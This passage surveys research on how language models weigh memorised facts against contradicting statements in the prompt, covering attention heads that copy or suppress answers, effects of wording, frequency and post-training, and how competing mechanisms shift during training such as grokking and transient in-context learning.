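This version of the test comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers combined 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make about 63,000 prompts, and gave them to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could search its 210 million documents for each country and city.

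The models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that were common in the training text. They also gave it more often as model size increased, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. Both results fit the idea that a pathway gets stronger the more it is used in training.

Models also copied a rare false city, such as Palikir, more readily than a common one, such as Beijing, even though the word "Beijing" appears far more often in their training data. One possible reason is that a well-known city is strongly linked to its own country, which conflicts with the false statement.

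Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found a related effect in a model with one billion parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles in which they had labelled mentions of people, places and things, so they could count how often any two occurred together. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model accepted the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely occurred together in training. It was also more likely to accept a false answer that had rarely occurred with the subject. A model that has often seen Rome and France together may have learned other relations between them, which could make it less likely to accept the false one.

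Like Wang's results with redefined words, this evidence is correlational, because common countries may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the number of tokens in their names.

### Which heads set the balance

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced the stored answer and the copied one through GPT-2 Small. They used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model gave the copied answer ("Google" in this example) 96% of the time.

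In the early layers, the logit lens showed that the logit of "Apple" was highest at the word "iPhone", while that of "Google" was highest where the prompt states it. Later layers moved both answers to the last position. "Google" had the higher logit there after the fifth of the twelve layers, and attention contributed more to its lead than the feed-forward layers did.

The heads that favoured "Google" attended to that word in the prompt and copied it. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of the contributions against the copied answer. They also attended to "Google", but lowered its logit instead of raising that of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the copied word by five, the share of memorised answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

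Yu and colleagues found it easier to make a model answer from the prompt than from its memory. Pythia-1.4B normally gave the in-context answer 26% of the time and the memorised one 43%. Most of the remaining time, it repeated the name of the country. They found an attention head in layer 15 that promoted memorised answers, and multiplied its output by −0.7. In-context answers rose to 86% (the paper's abstract gives 88%), and memorised answers fell to 4%. Amplifying the same head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%.

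Scaling the head by −0.7 lowers the memorised answer's margin by 1.7 times the head's normal contribution, whereas switching the head off would lower it by just that contribution. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the head matters at its normal strength.

The change also increased the number of answers that began by repeating "The capital of" and the name of the country, from about 8,000 to more than 57,000. After the change, 92% of these answers ended with the false city. The reversed head may therefore have worked partly by making the model repeat the prompt's sentence, which leads to London.

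This head also seems to be specific to geography. Its output favours words such as "Italian" and "Naples", and when Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to facts about other subjects, both memorised and in-context answers became less common.

### How far the heads generalise

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced most of Ortu's results on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B. But attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of similar size to Pythia-6.9B. Only one head contributed strongly to copying, and support for the memorised answer was spread across many heads. Disabling the copying head or amplifying the two strongest opposing heads had little effect, raising the share of memorised answers from 15% to at most 22%.

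Llama may spread this work over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. About half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer, and the researchers could not explain why. According to other work, a slight change in the conflict can also change which answer a head promotes, so a head that promotes the stored fact on one set of prompts may not do so on another.

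The choice of topics had also affected the original results. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". For these prompts, a model could give the memorised answer by copying it from the product's name. After Dotsinski and colleagues amplified the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small, memorised answers were in the majority for vehicles, computers and internet services, but answers copied from the prompt's statement still outnumbered them in every other category.

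In another experiment, where the second sentence was a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 Small gave 2,158 memorised and 2,171 copied answers. Amplifying the two heads cut the copied answers to 175 but raised the memorised answers only to 2,751. On the remaining prompts, of which there were more than 1,300, the model gave some other answer. Suppressing the copied answer therefore produces the memorised answer only if the memorised answer already ranks above all the other alternatives.

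### Weak memory or strong copying

If a prompt falsely states that the capital of Poland is London and the model then answers "London", it may have a strong tendency to copy from the prompt, or it may not know that the capital is Warsaw. Researchers can separate these cases by asking the same question without the false statement.

Ortu and colleagues meant to use only facts that the model could recall, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Even after they removed the prompts it got wrong, GPT-2 Small gave the memorised answer just 5% of the time when the prompt contradicted that answer. Copying in this model is therefore strong enough to override facts it can recall.

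The largest replication, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), tested 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families on six kinds of fact. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters never named the right author of a book, even when the prompt did not contradict the fact, so their failure to do so when it did is not evidence that they prefer the prompt. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them.

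Across all 31 models and six kinds of fact, larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that a larger model always relies more on memory. It varied with the kind of fact:

| Kind of fact | Correlation between model size and memorised answers |
|---|---|
| Official languages | 0.43 |
| World capitals | 0.48 |
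| Company headquarters | 0.77 |
| Athletes' sports | 0.80 |
| Book authors | 0.81 |
| Company founders | 0.81 |

The correlation is weakest for official languages and capitals, which most of the models had stored. This suggests that a large part of the size effect comes from larger models storing more facts, and a smaller part from their relying more on facts that smaller models also store.

Reliance on memory also does not rise steadily with model size. Pythia-2.8B favoured the false capital over the true one on 29% of prompts, and Pythia-12B did so on 51%.

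### How the wording favours one answer

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed how the prompt asked for the capital. In the question format, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer. It gave that answer 71% of the time when the prompt continued with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The model had stored the correct capital throughout, but the question format led it to copy the false one from the prompt.

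Most other recent models were also very sensitive to wording. Across five ways of asking, the largest difference was 90 points in Pythia-12B and 93 in Qwen3-32B, but only 7 to 16 in the GPT-2 models.

No simple rule predicts which prompt wording makes a model more likely to answer from memory. Dotsinski and colleagues reasoned that repeating the false sentence up to its last word encourages copying. The results for GPT-2 Small fit this reasoning, as its share of memorised answers rose from 5% with the repeated sentence to 50% with a question. Qwen3-14B did the opposite, copying every time when asked a question and far less often when the sentence was repeated.

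The opening word of the prompt also affected how often GPT-2 Small gave the memorised answer. It did so 6.4% of the time after "Assess", 5.0% after "Redefine", 3.4% after "Fact Check" and 1.9% after "Review". It was therefore more likely to repeat a falsehood after "Fact Check" than after "Redefine", which would surprise a human reader.

Explicit instructions have clearer effects. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five chat models 100 questions, each with a short document containing a false answer. When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time. Another instruction warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge. This reduced false answers to 6% in GPT-5.5, 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 51% in Llama 4 Maverick and 71% in DeepSeek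 V3.

The instruction acted much like task demand in the Stroop model. The false statement and the stored facts were the same in both conditions, so the instruction must have caused the difference. The instruction had much less effect in Llama and DeepSeek, either because they followed it less well or because copying was stronger in them.

### Text around the false statement

Models are more likely to repeat a false claim when a fluent passage supports it. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. The share of in-context answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. It rose by only one or two points in most GPT-2 models, which already copied the claim about 90% of the time, but went from 39% to 97% in Qwen3-Base-8B.

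Jeripity Venkata reconciles two earlier studies by pointing to the quality of their passages. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages, and models still gave their memorised answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used passages written to support a false answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Swapping a name can leave the rest of a passage pointing to the original answer, which may explain the difference. But Jeripity Venkata did not compare the two kinds of passage directly, and the two studies used different models.

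Coherence may not be the only reason such passages work, because a passage about a claim can also mention the false answer several times, and repetition alone has a strong effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues simply stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model chose it on 85–97% of prompts.

Even unrelated text can have a large effect. The researchers put 128 tokens of text between the false statement and the question, either a paragraph about plant cells or true statements about other countries' capitals. The table shows how often Pythia models preferred the false capital to the true one.

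| Model | Nothing in between | Plant cells | Other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 89% | 90% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 95% | 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 93% | 41% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54% | 81% | 36% |
| Pythia-12B | 51% | 62% | 31% |

The paragraph about plant cells is irrelevant to whether London is the capital of Poland, but placing it between the false statement and the question made Pythia-2.8B choose the false capital about three times as often. When the same paragraph came before the statement, so that the question followed the statement directly, the model chose the false capital on only 41% of prompts. A tendency to copy more from recent text does not easily explain this result, because moving the statement closer to the question reduced copying.

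Outside the Pythia family, the same paragraph had no consistent effect. It raised in-context answers by 23 points in one Ministral-3 model, but lowered them by 39 points in another and by 28 points in Qwen3-4B. A supporting passage consistently favours the answer in the prompt, but the effect of unrelated text depends on the model, and nobody has yet explained why.

Language models can copy an answer from the prompt even when the prompt negates it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which is true and gives no reason to answer "London". Pythia-12B's preference for the false capital fell from 51% to 9%, but Pythia-160M's stayed at about 97%. With the plant-cell paragraph in between, Pythia-2.8B still chose the false capital on 64% of the negated prompts. Copying is faulty here under either reading of the task, because the answer contradicts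 both the prompt and the model's stored fact.

### Opposite effects of post-training

Fouilhé and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions or reason in writing. They used the original question format:

| Post-trained models | Change in memorised answers, capitals | Change, all six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 points | −12.7 points |
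| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 points | +20.9 points |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 points | −5.0 points |

Individual models differ even more than these averages do. On questions about book authors, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

Post-training can therefore change the balance considerably, but these figures may not describe how the models behave in normal use. The researchers kept the prompts identical by giving every model plain text, without the formatting that chat models expect. They also limited answers to ten tokens, which left reasoning models no room to reason. Since wording can change a model's answers by up to 95 points, part of the apparent effect of post-training may be a change in how the model responds to this format.

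### Why frequency seems not to matter in some models

Fouilhé and colleagues could not search the training text of most of their models, so they estimated how often each country is mentioned from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. They counted a model as supporting the frequency effect if it met two conditions. The rank correlation between a country's frequency and its share of memorised answers had to be at least 0.3, and that share had to be at least five points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. The table compares some of these with some that did not.

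| Model | Memorised answers, rarest tenth | Most common tenth | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 11% | 75% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2% | 66% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 9% | 41% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25% | 24% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 9% | 0.07 |

The researchers suggest two explanations for the exceptions. The Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even rarely mentioned countries so well that more exposure makes no difference. Alternatively, the general collection of text may not represent Qwen3's training data well.

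The choice of stand-in for training frequency matters. Gottesman and colleagues, who knew exactly what text their models were trained on, found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted recall better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. But a poor stand-in alone can't easily explain the Qwen3 results. The Qwen3-Base models reportedly had the same amount of training, and the same frequency estimates worked well for the four smaller ones, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.72. If the estimates were badly wrong for Qwen3's training text, they should have failed for those models too.

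The same comparison shows that a large amount of training is not enough to remove the effect. If saturation is the explanation, it must depend on model size as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide some support for this. They asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. Quality followed an S-shaped curve:

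quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, γ is a constant and σ is the logistic function. In the fit to 16 of the models, α was 1.48 and β was 0.46, so making a model ten times larger helped about as much as making a topic 1,600 times more common. Frequency has little effect at either end of the curve. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest score, quality was almost unrelated to frequency (a correlation of 0.02).

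Saturation was incomplete even in that model, which scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Saturation is more plausible for world capitals, which are much better known. But reliable recall does not by itself remove the frequency effect when the prompt contradicts a stored fact. Pythia-12B, one of the models that knew at least 85% of the capitals, still relied on memory far more for common countries than for rare ones.

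A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that frequency could hardly change how often it gave the memorised answer, which in the question format was less than 3% of the time for every group of countries. Suppose a country's frequency adds 2 nats to the memorised answer's margin over the copied one. If the margin rises from −1 to +1, the memorised answer's probability rises from 27% to 73%. If copying is 6 nats stronger, the margin rises from −7 to −5, and the probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The effect on the margin is the same in both cases, but counting answers reveals it only in the first.

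Jeripity Venkata's experiments show this within the same models. The 450 questions were divided into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often each model accepted a false statement about the least and most popular subjects. In the middle condition, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. The last condition used the smaller set of 100 questions.

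| Model | False statement alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 99% | 95% → 72% | 12% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 99% | 95% → 71% | 12% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 97% | 96% → 95% | 12% → 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% → 72% | 85% → 54% | 56% → 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% → 94% | 64% → 43% | 77% → 39% |

With the false statement alone, popularity made almost no difference in four of the five models. In three of those four, a clear difference appeared once the model had already given an answer. Gemini showed a difference mainly when the instruction favoured its own knowledge. So finding no frequency effect with one prompt doesn't rule out an effect with another.

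Some of the difference may arise because models have less stored knowledge of obscure subjects. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 40%, and the main analysis did not control for whether a model could answer correctly without the document. This could matter, because in a related condition where the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, Llama accepted the false statement 57% of the time when that answer had been right and 83% when it had been wrong.

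Qwen3-Base-14B is the best candidate for real saturation. It gave the memorised answer between 21% and 32% of the time in every group of countries, so frequency could have moved the rate in either direction. Qwen3-32B is harder to judge, because its rate of memorised answers stayed between 9% and 16% in this format but rose to 95% after "Of course". Measuring the margin for each country under several wordings would show whether frequency still strengthens the memorised answer in these models even when it doesn't change which answer they give.

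## How the balance between mechanisms changes during training

The studies of stored facts compared finished models, so they could measure which answer the models gave but not how the mechanism behind it came to control the output. Other researchers have tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They found that control of the output can shift from one mechanism to another partway through training, and that the mechanism that loses control may stay in the model afterwards.

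### A stage at which models favour the wrong name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears once. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave sentences like this to checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They counted how often the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one.

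Pythia-160M started near chance (50%), fell to 31.7% after 2,000 training steps and later rose to nearly 100%. The two larger models fell to 29.3% and 36.3% before they recovered. Meanwhile, Pythia-160M steadily improved at predicting text in general, with its average loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the same size, which differed in the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. Their lowest scores averaged 27.7%. But the dip reflects a shift between two unlikely answers. At Pythia-160M's low point, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and the model's top choice was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

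To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads whose removal helped the right name, then tested a fixed set of them on new prompts. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. This raised the right name's margin over the repeated one by 0.80 nats in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. When they changed only the information these heads took from John's first mention, so that it carried a different name, the heads' support moved to that name. The heads therefore seem to copy names rather than raise the repeated name for some less specific reason.

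The researchers also replaced the internal state at one word with a random vector of the same length. The table shows how this changed the correct name's margin in Pythia-160M.

| Disrupted word | At the low point | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First "John" | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Second "John" | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| "Mary" | −3.54 | −9.06 |

The state at the second "John" hurts the right answer early in training but strongly supports it by the end. The first row suggests that copying doesn't go away. In the finished model, the state at the first "John" still counts against the right name by about two nats, almost as much as at the low point, so something else must outweigh it for the right name to win. This evidence is indirect because the replacement removes everything in the state, not only what the copying heads use.

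### A suppressing head that develops later

In Pythia-160M, head 9 in layer 8 helps outweigh the copying by lowering the repeated name's logit. At the low point, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" and lowered that name's logit by only 0.03. A thousand steps later, it gave 85% of its attention to that word and lowered the logit by 1.34. By the end of training, the figures were 93% and 6.22.

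Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's parameters from the finished model into the same head of the model at the low point, and left the rest of that early model unchanged.

| Model | Margin at the low point | Margin with the mature head | Share of the total gain | Accuracy with the mature head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% | 89% |
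| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% | 81% |

The transplanted head read the early model's internal states, so those states must already have contained much of the information it uses. Other components account for the rest of the gain. Removing the head from the finished models also weakened their preference for the right name, but accuracy stayed between 78% and 99%.

Similar reversals at the second mention, or in response to the repetition, occurred in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, but Dahiya and Blondin established the account of copying and suppressing heads only for the three Pythia models in the table. They don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once there is a copied name to suppress, or the training data may determine the order. The dip appeared in all three runs with reshuffled data, so it doesn't depend on one particular sequence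 of documents. But reshuffling doesn't change the overall mix of text, so the mix may still matter.

### Copying an ending or combining two definitions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying from the prompt and applying its definitions give different answers. Each prompt describes a small invented language. Its examples might show that "big" adds the ending "-or", "small" "-il", "one" "-um" and "many" "-nak". The prompt then gives three of the four combinations of size and number, including "big one zud" as "zud-or-um", and the model must produce the fourth, such as "big many wug".

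Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings of the closest example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured copying with the copy probability:

P(copy) = p(copied form) / (p(copied form) + p(correct form))

The copy probability is another way of expressing the margin. For example, it is about 12% when the correct form is ahead by 2 nats.

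A second measure, D, compares how much two parts of the prompt control the answer. The researchers blocked attention from the answer position to one part at a time and recorded how far the margin moved:

D = |change from blocking the copied ending| − |change from blocking the requested value|

In the example, the copied ending is "-um" and the requested value is "many". In Qwen3-8B, blocking the copied ending changed the margin by 0.87 nats on average and blocking the requested value changed it by 10.41, so D was −9.54. A negative D means the requested value has more control.

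Yang and colleagues tested 17 models, which fell into three groups.

| Group | Models | Copy probability | Correct form ranked first of four | Wrote the correct form unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Five Pythia models, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.73–0.91 | 1–12% | 0–5% |
| Undecided | OLMo-2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.49–0.58 | 11–34% | 1–6% |
| Combining | Five larger Qwen models, OLMo-2-7B and 13B, Gemma-3-4B | 0.00–0.21 | 69–100% | 30–93% |

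Model size doesn't explain why some models copied and others combined, because Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined. The models also differ in training data and design, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison.

Both influences were present in a model from each group. In Pythia-2.8B, which copies, blocking the copied ending moved the margin between the two forms from −2.1 to +2.6 nats. In Qwen3-8B, which combines, blocking the requested value moved it from +8.9 to −1.5 nats. In each case, blocking the stronger influence reversed the model's preference.

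### Control shifts before accuracy rises

The same group tracked OLMo-2-7B through pretraining. The table shows how much text the model had trained on when each ability passed a fixed threshold.

| Ability | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first property alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt shows | 224 billion |
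| Gives the right ending for the second property alone | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains control (D becomes negative) | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the correct new combination first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the new combination without options on 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

For a long time the model scored below the 25% expected by chance with four options, because the closest example led it to a particular wrong answer, much as copying led Pythia to the repeated name. At 630 billion tokens, the correct and copied forms were about equally probable, but the correct form still ranked first on fewer than a quarter of prompts, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change in control.

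With a second set of prompts, the shift fell in the same interval and accuracy rose at about 1.8 trillion tokens. The order is less consistent elsewhere. Yang and colleagues followed 17 training series, seven of which ended with accuracy above chance. In these seven, D first became negative before accuracy passed chance or at the same checkpoint. But in an older OLMo run, D hovered around zero and became negative for good only after accuracy had started to rise, and Marin-8B had already passed both points at its first public checkpoint. The ten series that did not end above chance showed no lasting shift. When the researchers replaced the endings with arbitrary codes, OLMo-2-7B's shift and its rise in accuracy happened at about the same time.

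A shift in control usually comes before success, but these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the shift causes it. Results from direct training on the task suggest that the shift doesn't have to come first. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B to give the correct combinations, accuracy passed chance after 10 or 20 steps and D became negative after 20.

The fine-tuned model also kept its tendency to copy. Blocking the copied ending still moved the margin by 2 to 8 nats, while the effect of the requested value grew from 2 nats to more than 20. People who learned to name shapes likewise didn't get worse at naming colours, although colour naming lost its advantage. The copied ending also kept some influence in OLMo-2-7B, where silencing the five heads that most favoured copying helped the correct form about as much at 1 trillion tokens, after the shift, as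 at 168 billion, before it.

### Suppressing copying does not create the right answer

If copying only hid a working mechanism for combining endings, weakening the copying should let the model write the correct form. Yang and colleagues tested this by training SmolLM2-360M on about a billion more tokens while penalising ten copying heads for attending to the copied ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about 33% to less than 1%. The copy probability was about 0.56 after this training, compared with 0.90 in the released model, but the model never wrote the correct form.

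An intervention on Pythia-2.8B had a more mixed result. The researchers replaced the output of 16 attention heads that are good at copying repeated sequences. When they supplied the first part of the answer, the model chose the correct last ending 49% of the time, up from 18%, so suppressing copying did uncover some ability to make this choice. But when the model had to write the whole form itself, its success rate rose only from 5% to 11%.

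Suppose the copied form has a score of 5, the correct form 2 and a third form 4. Lowering the copied form's score to 1 puts the correct form ahead of it, but the third form now has the highest score. The same thing often happened when researchers suppressed copied company names in GPT-2 Small.

This result differs from the bracket experiments, where amplifying existing heads was often enough. SmolLM2-360M seems to have lacked a complete mechanism for building the answer. Other heads may also have continued to copy, because even after the penalty, blocking the copied ending affected the margin more than blocking the requested value did.

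Unlike suppression, practice led the model to write the correct form. Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of the text in SmolLM2-1.7B's continued training with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings, followed by exercises in combining them. Within 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, the copy probability fell from 0.82 to nearly zero and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. This rose to 99% after a billion tokens. After the same amount of ordinary text alone, the copy probability was still about 0.84 and the model wrote the correct form 1% of the time. The practice documents had almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text.

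Two comparisons narrow down what made the documents work:

- Natural passages that defined a term and later used it had no effect, so seeing definitions wasn't enough.
- In SmolLM2-360M, documents that asked only for combinations they had already shown with another word worked about as well as documents that asked for new ones. The models wrote the correct form 65–77% of the time in the first case and 71–84% in the second.

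The useful practice therefore seems to have been answering questions by means of temporary definitions. Rehearsing missing combinations was not necessary.

The documents had the same general format as the test, so it is unclear how far the skill extends. SmolLM2-360M also improved on versions of the test with codes and on versions with Southern Quechua noun endings. SmolLM2-1.7B's scores on five other tasks changed by at most three points, but its initial scores on those tasks were too low to make them a good test of transfer. Five larger models trained on similar documents also failed to meet the researchers' standard for transfer to other tasks.

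Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on a different kind of exercise, which gave new meanings to labels, terms or rules taken from real documents. The model's accuracy at classifying text with made-up labels rose by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three datasets it had not trained on. But its performance on the endings task didn't change, so practice in one way of using a prompt did not strengthen the other.

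### How training can favour a cheaper solution

Practice explains why a mechanism gets stronger, but not why it replaces one that already gives the right answers in training. Researchers have studied this mainly in small networks that learn modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. With 113 as the divisor, 100 + 50 gives 37. These networks often memorise their training examples first and fail on new ones, then start to answer new ones correctly much later in training. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

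Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attributed the change to a difference in cost between two circuits (their term for mechanisms), one that memorises and one that applies a general rule. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The network then minimises

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the parameters, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of the penalty. Higher logits for the right answers reduce the prediction loss, but they usually require larger parameters.

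A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits for a small parameter norm. If a memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the training examples but the general one is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the memorising one reduces the total loss. The general circuit takes over late because it takes longer to learn. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues found no delay when both circuits learned equally fast, and the general circuit never took over when it was less efficient.

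Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A general circuit needs the same norm however many examples it covers, while a memorising circuit needs more for each new example. Suppose the general circuit needs a squared norm of 400 to give right answers a logit of 10, and memorising needs 0.2 per example for the same logit. Memorising is more efficient with 1,000 examples, where it needs 200, but less efficient with 3,000, where it needs 600. The critical dataset size in this invented case is 2,000, where both need 400.

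Varma and colleagues tested the first part of this argument by training some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise, and others on enough data to make them rely on the general rule. With more training examples, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit, but the others did not. The results for both groups varied considerably between runs.

They then took networks that had learned the general rule perfectly and continued training them on only some of the same examples. Below a threshold number of examples, accuracy on the rest fell sharply to nearly zero. No new example contradicted the rule, so a correct mechanism can lose control just because the data that favored it were removed. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the threshold, as the theory predicted. Among 200 networks trained from scratch on slightly more examples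 than the estimated threshold, at least six settled at intermediate accuracy, which is consistent with two closely matched circuits.

The main weakness of this explanation is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned to generalise on modular addition and subtraction while their parameter norm kept rising, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged that their account was incomplete, and suggested that training may favour efficient circuits even without an explicit penalty. If so, the general idea could still hold, but the experiments with weight decay don't test this.

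The amount of data also affects how soon the change happens. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 training runs in which the network eventually generalised. Doubling the share of examples used for training cut the time to generalisation by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. The formula explained 73% of the variation.

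Language models are harder to analyse in this way because, as Varma and colleagues point out, they combine many circuits for different parts of a task, and these circuits vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. The sharp change in modular addition depends on the circuits falling into two clearly separate groups.

### Competing strategies that share components

Two strategies can also help each other develop before one displaces the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled images and then a third for the network to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

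The network could therefore copy the label of the matching image, which is the in-context strategy, or recall the character's label from memory. It hardly ever used memory alone, and recalled a label only if that label also appeared in the sequence.

Swapping the two labels in a sequence showed which strategy controlled the network's answer. Early in training, the network answered with the swapped labels, and later it gave the labels it had learned. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as control shifted from the labels in the sequence to the learned ones.

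Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which copy a label to the output, but they differed in the first layer. The first-layer heads initially attended to the previous item, which linked each label to its image, and later attended to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues put the fully trained second layer into earlier checkpoints, and the networks still changed strategy at the same point. Freezing the first layer stopped the strategy from changing.

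This sharing helped the in-context strategy to form. When the researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, which made memory useless, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a fully trained network, even though that network had come to rely on memory. A mechanism that eventually controls the output can therefore help a competing mechanism to develop first.

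The researchers also trained networks first on data that only the memory strategy could solve, then on data that allowed both strategies. The in-context strategy appeared and then faded if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late.

Singh and colleagues summarised these dynamics in a simplified loss function:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × ‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the in-context and memory strategies. The vectors a and d each represent the parts that only one of the strategies uses, while the shared parts affect both errors. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, and α sets the size of the penalty. If μ is positive, a perfect in-context strategy still leaves a loss of μ × E₂, so training continues to improve the memory strategy and eventually drops the in-context one. If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the first term to zero, and the one that develops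 faster can stay in control.

The formula suggested that making the in-context strategy as accurate as its rival would preserve it. Normally, the matching image was a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers made the two images identical, the in-context strategy stayed in control.

### Data diversity and a race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a network to predict the next state in sequences generated by Markov chains, each of which sets the probability of moving from any of ten states to any other. They varied the number of different chains used in training. The network could identify which training chain had produced a sequence and use the probabilities it had memorised for that chain, or it could count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Memorising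 is more accurate on chains used in training, but counting also works on new ones.

The networks memorised the rules when there were fewer than about 94. With more rules, they learned the general method first, but switched to memorising after sufficiently long training if there were fewer than roughly 7,000. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the same shift during long training. Above roughly 7,000 rules, the networks should keep the general method indefinitely, though this number is an extrapolation.

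In this task, longer training can replace a general rule with memorisation, the reverse of what happens in grokking. Memorising eventually gives a lower loss on the training rules, so training can favour it even though it fails on new rules.

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race. Suppose the network's prediction p combines two circuits:

p = ϑpₐ + (1 − ϑ)p_b

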